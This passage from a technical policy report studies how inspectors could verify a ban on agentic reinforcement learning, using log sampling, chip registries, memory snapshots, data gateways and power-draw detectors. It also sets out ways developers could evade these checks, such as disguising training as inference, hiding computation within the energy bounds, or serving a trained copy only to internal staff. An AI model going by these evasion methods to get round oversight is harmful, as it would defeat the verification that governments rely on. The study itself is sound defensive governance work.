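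The scaffold doesn't change weights or give rewards, so Claims A and B can both be true, and every binding check can pass, while the system acts autonomously. Reinforcement learning makes a model better at acting autonomously, as the *SETA* results showed, but a ban on training agents doesn't stop anyone from putting a capable certified model in a scaffold.

Users can also run a scaffold on their own computers, and the developer may then see only a series of requests. An agreement that aims to prevent this needs a separate rule on use, perhaps a limit on which tools a model may control or how many actions it may take without human approval. The inspector's list of tools would help enforce such a rule for the developer's own products, but not for scaffolds that users build.

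### When 1% of requests go to another model

Suppose a developer answers 10 million requests a day. W handles 99% of them, and an undeclared copy trained with agentic reinforcement learning handles the other 100,000. The developer logs every request and commits to the log before the inspector chooses a sample. The probability that n random requests include at least one answered by the copy is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

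For n = 299, this is just over 95%. The inspector also has to recognise the copy's answer. If the check detects each such answer with probability q, the number of requests needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one is

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.01q)

| Chance of recognising an answer from the copy | Requests to check |
|---|---|
| 100% | 299 |
| 50% | 598 |
| 10% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 29,956 |

Even the last row is only 0.3% of one day's requests. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, a sample of 299 would produce about three false alarms, roughly as many as there are answers from the copy. The inspector would need to recheck the flagged requests with a more sensitive method. Averaging over the whole sample wouldn't solve this, since 99% of the answers came from W and would hide the difference.

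Without the log, the inspector has to send test requests through the public interface. Zhang and colleagues ask for random numbers and look for replies that would be unusual for the declared model. *SLICE* (2026) describes a favourable case in which each model's most common reply was one that the other almost never gave, so a single reply was strong evidence of which model had answered.

For a typical pair of commercial models, Zhang and colleagues needed about 8 requests to distinguish an honest service from one that diverted 40% of its traffic, 16 requests at 20%, 32 at 10% and 64 at 5%. If the trend continues, 1% would take about 320. But for very similar models, the number of requests grows with the inverse square of the diverted share, so going from 5% to 1% multiplies it by 25 instead of 5. Zhang and colleagues had the most difficulty distinguishing closely related models, and a further-trained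 copy of W could be very similar to W.

These calculations for test requests also assume that the developer diverts requests at random. If only its own research staff can use the copy, W will answer every request from an outside inspector, so test requests won't detect the copy however many the inspector sends. A random sample from the log would still work if the log includes the staff's requests. If the developer left them out, the inspector would need separate evidence of unrecorded work, such as data from network taps.

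Suppose the inspector samples 299 requests from the complete March log and finds, using a check that never misses the copy, that W produced every answer. The inspector can then say with 95% confidence that other models answered fewer than 1% of that month's logged requests. The developer could load a different file on 1 April. Unannounced checks throughout the year would make that riskier, but would cover only the services the inspector samples. Somebody could still run the weekend copy in another building while every answer sampled from the public service came from W.

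## Measuring the gap left by training on copies

In the earlier example, a developer with 100,000 accelerators spends ten hours of one weekend training a copy of W. With dates added, and assuming no other run breaks the rule, the sequence looks like this:

| Date | Event | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | The inspector certifies W | True | True |
| Friday 5 March | Somebody copies W to another set of machines | True | True |
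| Saturday 6 March | The developer trains the copy off the record, rewarding success at multi-step tasks | True | False |
| Monday 8 March | The inspector hashes W again, re-runs more segments and samples answers from the public service, and every check passes | True | False |

The agreement bans a kind of training, so copying W doesn't break it. Claim B becomes false at the first reinforcement learning step on Saturday, and deleting the copy on Sunday wouldn't make it true again. The certificate for W remains accurate throughout.

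Shavit concedes that published transcripts can't rule out other training, and notes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that once a run has produced a forbidden model, people can copy the weights undetectably and use them on consumer chips. A lawful W is just as easy to copy. The paper's monitoring scheme excludes small training runs, including fine-tuning of large existing models, and leaves the spread of trained models as a separate problem. Shavit thinks enforcing rules on every small run would mean policing people's personal computers, which would be unacceptable.

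### What the developer can do with the copy

The developer might keep the trained copy for its own staff, perhaps to do research or write software. Test requests sent through the public service would then not reach it.

It could also release the copy through another company or under another name. The checks that tie W to the declared service would still pass, because they don't cover the other service.

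Or the developer could use the copy to improve the declared model. The copy could write training examples, as the specialist models in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) did for the final model. The developer could also merge the two sets of weights, most simply by averaging them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the developers used reinforcement learning to train separate experts for search, tool use and other work, then merged the experts' weights into one model.

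Merging is the easiest of these uses to detect from the declared model's transcript. It changes the weights in a way that training on the declared data would not, so a re-run of that segment should fail unless the developer declares the merge. If the developer declares it, the inspector can ask for a transcript of every model merged. Private use and release elsewhere leave no trace in W or its transcript.

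### Comparing the assumed run with real ones

The weekend run takes a million accelerator-hours. The fleet's 100,000 accelerators can supply 100,000 × 8,760 = 876 million accelerator-hours a year, so the run uses 0.11% of that capacity. At $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumes for its own chips, the run would cost $2 million.

That is a lot compared with most published runs. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 512 H800 chips about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours, and cost $202,000. With the later R1 model and its data included, the total was 147,000 GPU-hours and $294,000. These figures exclude the cost of the base model. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent 100,000 GPU-hours on their longest run and more than 400,000 on the whole study.

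Many projects use far less. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, lists a run that used a single chip to train an adapter for a model with 32 billion weights. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) and *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describe models for particular languages, and *KPHarness* (2026) describes a game-playing agent. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) collects the costs of small open projects, including about $4,500 for DeepScaleR.

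| Reinforcement learning run | GPU-hours | Number of such runs in a million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 32-billion-weight model with an adapter (*What Broke & Why*) | 28 | 36,000 |
| Model for Indian languages | 763 | 1,300 |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | 1,697 | 590 |
| DeepScaleR | 3,800 | 260 |
| Game-playing agent (*KPHarness*) | 12,155 | 82 |
| Longest run by Khatri and colleagues | 100,000 | 10 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 10 |

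The last column is only a rough guide because the projects used different chips. Most of these runs trained models to give single answers, so a narrow ban on multi-step training would not cover them. The game-playing agent is closer to what a tool-only agreement would forbid, and the developer could fit 82 runs of that size into the weekend.

At 40% of a chip's peak speed, the weekend run would just exceed the limit of 10^24 operations in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues. But reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which uses less of a chip's peak speed. Epoch AI, a research group, assumes 5–20% of peak for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pre-training. At 5–20%, the weekend run would perform 1.8 × 10^23 to 7.2 × 10^23 operations. Counted on its own, it would need approval but would not be prohibited.

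By the same calculation, training the game-playing agent took fewer than 10^22 operations, too few even to need approval. The 16 H100 chips that the draft lets anyone keep outside a monitored facility could do the same training in about a month, if the model fitted in their memory.

### How the share of reinforcement learning has grown

Leading developers now put much more of their computing into this stage. DeepSeek's published figures show part of the change. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), post-training, the final stage that includes reinforcement learning, took 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 0.18%. A month later, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much computing as its pre-training, according to Khatri and colleagues. By December 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2* reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pre-training.

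The American companies publish less. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar jump from Grok-3 to Grok-4. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share of total compute for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million. Those models are thousands of times smaller than the leading ones, so the trend may not continue.

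Cursor, a company that makes programming software, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports a Cursor vice-president as saying that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. In The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the same person says the base accounted for a quarter of the pretraining, which would leave the share of reinforcement learning unknown. For the next version, Composer 2.5, *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's own training at 85% of the total. Cursor also trained on ordinary code before the reinforcement learning began, so neither figure is for reinforcement learning alone.

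Cursor's GPU-hours aren't public, so these figures are rough estimates. Suppose the base model took as much computing to train as DeepSeek-V3, about 2.8 million GPU-hours. If that was a quarter of the total for Composer 2, Cursor added about 8 million GPU-hours. If it was 15% of the total for Composer 2.5, Cursor added about 16 million.

So a million hours is probably far more than a developer needs to train a modest agent but too little to match a leading one. In the example, even 16 million hours would be only 1.8% of the fleet's annual capacity.

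### How small the trained change can be

The developer doesn't need to change every weight in the copy. With low-rank adaptation, usually called LoRA, it leaves each large matrix of weights alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + γ · BA

Here γ is a fixed scale. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. In the smallest version, called rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so together they hold 8,192 weights.

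Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that rank-1 adapters learned mathematics through reinforcement learning as well as full training did. A rank-1 adapter for a model with 8 billion weights has about 3 million weights, or about 6 megabytes at two bytes each.

Thinking Machines attribute this to how little information reinforcement learning gives the model. A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit, however long the attempt was. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, so the rewards gave it at most about 320,000 bits. By the same reasoning, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts gave it at most about 0.7 megabytes. Thinking Machines predict that a small adapter could reproduce R1-Zero's results, but they didn't test this.

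Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained a much smaller update. They fixed a set of random patterns and trained only a few numbers that control how strongly each pattern changes the model. With 13 of these numbers, which take up 26 bytes, a model with 7.6 billion weights scored 91% on a test of school mathematics. It's hard to tell how much of that was improvement, because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another.

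Their averages over six mathematics tests are more useful:

| Numbers trained | Average score, in percent |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 |

Training 196 parameters achieved 87% of the gain from training all of the model's parameters. Supervised training did much worse with so few parameters, probably because the model has to learn every detail of the example texts, whether or not it helps solve the problem.

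Neither group tested multi-step work with tools, and Morris and colleagues suggest that their model may have seen similar problems in pre-training. Cursor trained all of Composer 2's weights. A few megabytes might hold much of what agentic training adds, but these results don't justify assuming that 26 bytes could turn a chatbot into a capable agent.

Using a small adapter doesn't reduce the run's computation in proportion to the adapter's size, because the model still has to generate all the attempts. In the main reinforcement learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, generating text took 81% of the time for one model and 87% for the other. An adapter does reduce the number of machines the developer needs at once. According to Thinking Machines, full training usually takes about ten times as many accelerators as running the same model, while training an adapter takes only slightly more than running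 it. A group of machines set up to answer users could therefore train an adapter with little rearrangement.

### Copies in other people's hands

So far the developer has trained the copy itself. If it publishes the weights, anyone with enough chips can train a copy, and this already happens openly. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor's researchers trained Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion weights, using large-scale reinforcement learning. The model made groups of attempts at programming tasks, editing files and running commands in copies of real working environments, and learned from rewards for good solutions. A tool-only agreement would forbid this kind of training.

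Cursor didn't mention Kimi when it launched the model, and confirmed the connection only after users found references to it. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership.

If an agreement had been in force and Moonshot had given an inspector a perfect transcript for Kimi K2.5, the transcript would still have been accurate after Cursor trained its copy. The inspector could have examined every chip Moonshot owned without finding evidence of Cursor's training, because Moonshot didn't do it. Once a developer publishes its weights, claim B depends on what everyone else does with them.

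The open models available for this are good. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, as competitive with the best proprietary systems. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best open model was six to seven months behind the closed ones in cyber capabilities in October. Building on such models is also affordable for organisations outside the leading labs. *Thomson* (2026) reports that all the additional training of its larger model, including several stages of reinforcement learning, took 87,842 GPU-hours. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) notes that Thomson's developers started from open Qwen models whose own training details remain unavailable.

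Someone who steals a model's weights gets the expensive part of the work for free and pays only for the reinforcement learning. The developer may not know that the copy exists, so its declaration could be honest and still give the inspector no sign of the run.

Some companies also sell reinforcement learning as a service. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes one version, in which the customer supplies the prompts and a grader to score the answers, and OpenAI does the training. OpenAI is winding this service down and has closed it to new users. Existing users can still start jobs for some months, but only on o4-mini, an older model.

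Other services continue to offer training. Moonshot said in its statement that Cursor used a reinforcement learning platform hosted by Fireworks AI. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) describes Thinking Machines' Tinker as an adapter-based training service for researchers and developers. Somebody has used reinforcement learning on Tinker to teach Kimi K2 Thinking to tell better jokes, and the resulting adapter, *jokegen2-1t-rl*, is free to download.

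An inspector may find a hosted service easier to deal with than published weights. The provider runs the training on its own machines, so it can keep the prompts, attempts and rewards. An agreement could require the provider to declare its customers' runs as if they were its own. Without such a rule, the customer could claim that it trained nothing because it has no chips, and the provider could claim that it only rented out machines.

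### What custody rules can do

An agreement could require developers to register every copy of certified weights and log everyone who reads them. This would help against a thief or a disobedient employee if neither could edit the log. The inspector could also compare the register and log with other records.

Registration is less useful against the developer itself, which needs many legitimate copies. The 810-gigabyte model from earlier needs about 16 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so a fleet of 100,000 chips could hold 6,250 copies. The developer could start an undeclared run from any of them, and the register might still list 6,250 copies in their expected locations afterward.

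Another option is to limit how much data can leave a site. Suppose the site sends out 10 million answers a day, each 2,000 tokens long, at about four bytes per token, for a total of 80 gigabytes a day. If a thief could hide stolen data in 1% of this traffic, copying out the whole model would take nearly three years. A strict limit could therefore make theft over the network very slow, but guards would also need to stop anyone from carrying out a disk.

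The limit wouldn't affect a run inside the site. It also offers little protection once W exists in two places, because the developer can train an adapter at one site and send only the adapter to the other. A 6-megabyte adapter is less than a ten-thousandth of a day's traffic. Neither kind of custody rule can recall weights a developer has already published.

### Whether competitive training is too large to hide

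The best reason for optimism is that agentic training now takes so much compute. If matching the leading agents takes tens of millions of accelerator-hours, a cheat needs a large share of a big data centre for weeks, which makes the run easier to find. Shavit calculated how many chips an inspector would have to examine each year, using the chips' records of their own activity, for a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run. With 100,000 chips, catching a run the size of GPT-3's training (3 × 10^23 operations) would take about 24,300 examinations a year, while catching a run of 10^25 operations would take 771. At realistic speeds, the weekend run is about the size of GPT-3's, so it would be hard to find.

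This argument protects against a secret agent that rivals the best ones. A tool-only agreement bans weaker agents too, and a developer can get much of the benefit for much less computing. Khatri and colleagues found that performance on mathematics problems follows an S-shaped curve. If C is the compute spent and C½ is the amount that produces half of the possible gain, then

share of the gain = 1 / (1 + (C½ / C)^k)

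where k sets how steep the curve is. With k = 1, a run ten times as large as C½ gets 91% of the gain, and a run of exactly C½ gets 50%. A developer could therefore cut the run by 90% and lose less than half of the improvement. Agentic tasks may follow a different curve, but diminishing returns of some kind are likely.

The amount of compute needed for a given ability is also falling. Epoch AI thinks reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, though the data are thin. It also notes that a lot of AI compute lies outside the leading labs, so an inspector who watched only those labs would miss many other sites with enough chips.

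Training sites are also growing. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* announces a larger model, to be trained with ten times as much compute, and mentions the million H100-equivalents at the Colossus 2 data centre, which could supply a million accelerator-hours in one hour.

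## Accounting for computing that no transcript mentions

Examining W can't reveal a run on a copy, so the inspector has to start from the chips. A chip can do only so much work in a year. If the inspector knows how many chips the developer has and can explain what all of them did, no time remains for another run. In symbols:

U = N · T − D − I

N is the number of chips, T is the number of hours in the period, D is the accelerator-hours used by declared work, and I is the accelerator-hours chips stood idle. U is the accelerator-hours left unexplained. If U is smaller than the smallest run the agreement forbids, no forbidden run can have taken place on those chips. In the example, N · T is 876 million accelerator-hours a year, and the inspector has to get U below one million.

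This argument bears directly on claim B, but every term in it can be wrong. N is too low if the developer has chips the inspector doesn't know about. D is too high if the declared work needed less time than the developer reported. I is too high if some of the chips counted as idle were working.

### Listing the chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a directory of who owns each AI chip, starting at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. A group of governments would monitor those plants and follow the chips through packaging to their first owner. Owners would then report every sale and loss. Baker and colleagues describe a similar chain of custody, in which inspectors check random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction.

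The directory has to be very accurate. Running 114 chips all year would supply a million accelerator-hours, and 114 chips are only 0.11% of the developer's fleet of 100,000. To have a 95% chance of noticing that they were missing, the inspector would have to look for about 2,600 serial numbers chosen at random. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep 16 H100 chips unmonitored, so about seven such collections would match the capacity of the missing chips.

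Sampling also works only for chips on the list, because the inspector can't draw a serial number that nobody recorded. Any such list would start out missing many chips. By one estimate that Baker and colleagues cite, Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone, and Shavit warns that governments may be unable to locate chips sold before monitoring begins.

### Sampling what the chips hold in memory

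A chip that is training or running a large model holds part of the model's weights in its memory. Shavit proposes that the chip's built-in software pause the chip at random moments, copy those weights to the developer's storage and log a hash of the copy. The moments have to be random because a developer who knew them in advance could load different weights just before each one.

Later, the inspector picks chips from the directory, confirms their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the logged hashes. For each hash, the developer must supply the matching weights and a training transcript that leads to them. The inspector checks the transcript in the trusted cluster. If the developer has no valid transcript for a snapshot, the chip was working on something undeclared. Small runs need transcripts too, because the inspector can't tell from a fragment of the weights how long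 training lasted.

The number of chips to inspect in each period is

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / (a · T · C)) · (1 − e^(−f · M)))] · (M / T)

Here p is the desired chance of catching the run, H is its size in operations, and T is its length in days. C is the number of chips the developer owns, a is the number of operations a chip can do in a day, f is the number of snapshots each chip takes per day, and M is the number of days in an inspection period. The fraction H / (a · T · C) is the share of the chips that the run occupies. The term 1 − e^(−f · M) is the chance that a given one of those chips took at least one snapshot during the period. With one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day period, this chance is 95%.

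For a developer with 100,000 H100 chips and a 90% chance of detection, Shavit gets these figures:

| Training run | Operations | Chip-days at peak speed | Chips to inspect per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3,640 | 24,300 |
| PaLM, a Google language model | 2.6 × 10^24 | 29,600 | 2,980 |
| Projected model with 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10^24 | 115,000 | 771 |

Smaller runs need more inspections because they leave evidence on fewer chips. A run one-tenth the size occupies one-tenth as many chips for the same length of time, so an inspector has to examine about ten times as many chips to find one that was used. Shavit also considered searching the whole world for the largest run in the table, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That would take about 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each examined 1,000 chips a year. The International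 Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The weekend run would need fewer than the 24,300 inspections the table gives for GPT-3's training, though both use about the same number of operations. The table assumes that chips always work at peak speed. Reinforcement learning runs them more slowly, so the same number of operations takes longer and leaves more snapshots. The run's million accelerator-hours are about 41,700 chip-days, 11 times the figure for GPT-3. If 1,000 chips did the run in six weeks, the formula gives about 2,100 inspections a year. If the whole fleet did it in ten hours, about 4% of the chips would hold a snapshot of it, and inspecting 56 chips that month would be enough.

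The method also suits a ban on reinforcement learning because any snapshot taken after the first forbidden step is evidence of a violation. Shavit designed the calculation for a limit on operations, under which snapshots from early in a run don't prove a violation because the developer might have stopped in time. For that kind of limit, the calculation therefore guarantees detection only for runs of twice the limit.

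Shavit notes that the chips could also take snapshots of weights held for inference (running a finished model). A chip generating rollouts has to hold a recent version of the model in training, which stops matching the declared weights W after the first update. A chip serving users should hold W or a declared conversion of it. The inspector can therefore tell the two chips apart by the weights in memory, even though they may be doing the same kind of calculation. The snapshot has to include any adapter as well as the base weights.

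The method's main weakness is its reliance on the chip's own security. Baker and colleagues describe the record of chip security features as mixed at best, and cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities found in Intel and AMD security technologies in 2024. If a flaw were in the hardware itself, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Some chips might also be exempt. Data centres use the same hardware for climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knew of no reliable way to separate that work from training. Until someone finds one, the guarantee would cover only the chips the developer allows the inspector to monitor.

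### Recording what enters and leaves a site

An inspector who can't trust the chips could instead monitor the data entering and leaving the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a gateway that handles all of this traffic. The gateway hashes the data passing in each direction and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the developer stores the data. The inspector can later pick any hash and require the developer to submit the corresponding data to a secure facility, which checks whether declared work explains it.

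Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive optical splitters give the developer a copy of everything that goes to the inspector, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else has leaked. To stop the developer from hiding messages in details that a hash check wouldn't catch, the gateway replaces arbitrary numbers in the packet headers with random ones that both sides helped to generate, and evens out the timing of the packets.

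If 0.1% of the traffic records are false, 3,200 random challenges of this kind give the inspector a 96% chance of finding at least one. That chance doesn't depend on the total amount of traffic, so a large site needs no more challenges than a small one.

But at a rate of 0.1%, the site in the earlier example, with 80 gigabytes of answers a day, could still misreport 80 megabytes a day. A 6-megabyte adapter is the size of 750 of those answers, or 0.0075% of the total. For a 95% chance of finding it, the inspector would need about 40,000 challenges for that day's traffic. The inspector must also be able to reproduce declared answers exactly, since any unexplained variation could carry a message. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that modern inference software allows this if the verifier knows certain settings.

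Cankaya and colleagues leave it to others to replay the challenged work, decide whether it complied with the rules, guard the building against other ways of communicating, and find undeclared sites. They expect that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device.

The gateway also doesn't stop a hidden run, though it is meant to make the results hard to take out or use from outside. The developer could openly bring in a copy of W, train it and leave it there. Claim B would then be false, even though no record would be. If staff outside the data centre used the trained copy, its answers would have to pass through the gateway, and the inspector might find that no declared model could have produced them.

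### What the electricity supply can show

An inspector can install a power meter outside the chips, where the developer's software can't alter the readings. The simplest use is to work backwards from energy to computation:

energy = (energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead

An inspector can't calculate the exact number of operations from a chip's total energy use, because the energy per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured this variation on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). An operation in a common 16-bit number format took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. An inspector who sees only the total can't tell whether each declared operation took 2.19 picojoules, or took 1.10 while hidden work used the rest. The difference of 1.09 picojoules is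 enough for two hidden 8-bit operations, at 0.51 picojoules each, for every declared one.

Hidden work also takes time on the chip. Accounting for both time and energy limits, Kimpson and colleagues calculate that energy readings can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the chip performs 8-bit operations faster than operations in that format. This bound is deliberately pessimistic, but in their own tests they fitted in hidden work equal to 0.41 of capacity without using more energy than an honest run might.

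More information lowers the bound. Each row of this table adds one item to those above it:

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Hidden work that the readings can't exclude, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work takes when re-run | 0.34 |
| Any hidden work resembles one of two tested language-model workloads | 0.071 |
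| The chips stayed active throughout, so their overhead never fell to that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

Even 0.059 of the fleet's year would be 52 million accelerator-hours at peak speed. That bound isn't achievable yet, because re-running the work helps only if the inspector also knows the chips' clock speed, and nobody has a deployable way to measure that independently. Kimpson and colleagues studied individual chips and don't give a bound for a whole data centre, so applying theirs to the fleet is only a rough guide.

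### Recognising the kind of work

Power readings are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a dip in power when the software updated the weights.

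Gargiulo and Kulp then tested four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It detected the remaining one 48% to 88% of the time, and adding a rule based on the dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%.

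A classifier trained on known disguises may not recognise a new one. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoids this problem by recording only permitted work and flagging anything that looks different. The study, published in November, used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a small model with 168 million weights. Permitted work was reading prompts, generating text and standing idle. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows of training, including training disguised in five different ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among periods of inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

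The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate per chip, 100,000 chips would give the inspector about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The true rate is uncertain because only half an hour of the test was spent generating text and the rest was idle time. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, not that it involved AI, since non-AI programs set off the detector almost continuously.

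The detector can also fail without any sign. When Kimpson mixed training into the recordings of permitted work, the detector missed hidden training and raised no alarms on permitted work. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the original recordings and regularly test the detector on known training. Testing it on ordinary training won't always reveal the fault, because in one case the faulty detector still flagged ordinary training but missed hidden training.

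Putting probes on individual chips takes a lot of equipment in a large fleet. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for a sign of training that a single meter could detect for a whole site. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results roughly once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with them. In simulations, a program that looked for this rhythm detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

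The simulated developer also tried to disguise its runs. The most successful disguise escaped detection in 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the program caught 87% of the runs that used it. In a small training experiment, that disguise required 93% more computing to reach the same result.

In these simulations, the main training run normally used 90% of the site's computing power. Kimpson and colleagues tested shares as low as 20% and still detected every run. But if 1,000 of the developer's 100,000 chips did the weekend run over six weeks, its share would be about 1%. The program also responds to any regular rhythm of the right speed, including that of some kinds of inference, and nobody has yet tested it on measurements from a real data centre.

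### Why reinforcement learning is harder to spot

None of these experiments included reinforcement learning. Chips spend nearly all their time on gradient steps in pre-training, but in reinforcement learning they spend most of it on inference, generating rollouts. An inspector who recorded the chips' supply current during a reinforcement learning run would probably classify most of the run, correctly, as inference.

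The updates are also further apart. By DeepSeek's figures, R1-Zero's training made an update every 69 seconds on average, and a full cycle of generating answers and learning from them took about 18 minutes. The program for whole sites searches for patterns that repeat every 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so it might detect the short bursts of training but would not detect the longer cycle.

At R1-Zero's average rate, no more than about 7% of five-second recordings would contain a complete update. An inspector relying on a few brief visits could easily miss every update, while a probe that ran all day would record about 1,260 of them. Continuous monitoring therefore matters more for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. But a tool-only agreement permits many kinds of training, so the inspector can't treat every update as a violation. The times of the updates have to match a declared run, and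 somebody has to read that run's transcript.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a state that controls its own data centres might obscure the difference between training and inference. It also considers limiting the speed of connections between chips, which would allow inference but block large training runs. This limit would be less effective against reinforcement learning, because most of the computation there is inference.

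Users' answers usually leave the site, while rollouts can stay inside. If the inspector can estimate how much text the chips generated, they could compare it with how much left through the gateway, according to its records. The developer would have to explain the rest, which might include hidden reasoning, internal tests or synthetic training data. No study has tried this comparison, and its accuracy would depend on the accuracy of the inspector's estimate.

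### Searching for undeclared sites

Everything so far concerns only chips the inspector knows about. A hidden data centre isn't counted in N, so it adds nothing to U, and the accounts for the known sites would still balance.

Large sites are easier to find than small ones, but even a fairly large one may not stand out. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. A utility would notice that much demand but wouldn't know that AI chips were causing it. At the same ratio, the 1,000 chips in the example would draw about one megawatt. Power records are more useful when combined with satellite images, since an ordinary-looking building may use a surprising amount of electricity. But getting the records requires the utility's cooperation, and a site with its own generators might not appear in them. Intercepting communications wouldn't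 reveal much, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays on the site's internal network.

People may be a better source. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. All three can reveal hidden sites as well as undeclared work at known ones. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so governments could set them up fairly quickly. Intelligence findings are harder for other countries to verify, and interviews work less well if the people involved can lie convincingly.

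The chance that someone reports a run depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 98% with 200 people and 18% with ten. For this reason, Baker and colleagues doubt that personnel-based methods would be reliable for small-scale deployment of an AI model. The same doubt applies to a training run that occupies 1,000 chips for six weeks.

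### How accurate the accounts have to be

Suppose the inspector has done all this work and can explain 95% of the fleet's year. The remaining 5% is

0.05 × 876 million = 43.8 million accelerator-hours

This is enough for about 44 runs like the weekend run. It is also nearly three times the roughly 16 million hours estimated for Composer 2.5's additional training, so these accounts wouldn't rule out a secret attempt to match a leading agent.

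To exclude a single run of a million hours, the unexplained share has to be below 1/876, or 0.114%. The measurements have to be more accurate still. Suppose the inspector's estimate of U has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and that the inspector raises an alarm when the estimate exceeds a threshold t. To keep false alarms down to 5%, t has to be at least 1.645σ. To catch a run of a million hours 95% of the time, t can be no more than 1,000,000 − 1.645σ. Both conditions hold only if

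σ ≤ 1,000,000 / 3.29 ≈ 304,000 accelerator-hours

That is 0.035% of the fleet's annual capacity. Baker and colleagues suggest stricter thresholds for each check, in case a violation is split between known and hidden sites. To rule out even half a run at the known sites, the inspector would need σ to be half as large.

A large fleet can keep the error in the total below 0.035% even when the readings for individual chips are much less accurate, provided their errors are independent. If each chip's reading were off by 5% at random, most of the errors would cancel, and the error in the total would be 5% divided by the square root of 100,000, or 0.016%. Errors that affect every chip in the same way don't cancel. If every meter reads 0.2% low, the total is also 0.2% low, a shortfall of 1.75 million hours.

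The hardest shared error to remove may be in D, the time that declared work should have taken. Suppose the developer reports that its declared jobs took 500 million accelerator-hours at 35% of peak speed. If they could have run at 40%, they would have needed only 437.5 million hours, leaving 62.5 million for undeclared work. To keep this error below a million hours, the inspector would have to distinguish 35% of peak speed from 35.07%. Baker and colleagues list estimating a job's achievable speed as an open research problem.

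Closing the accounts more often makes some runs easier to exclude. The share of capacity that a million-hour run takes up depends on how long it lasts:

| Chips used | Length of the run | Share of the fleet's capacity during the run |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 hours | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100 hours | 10% |
| 1,000 | about six weeks | 1% |
| 114 | one year | 0.11% |

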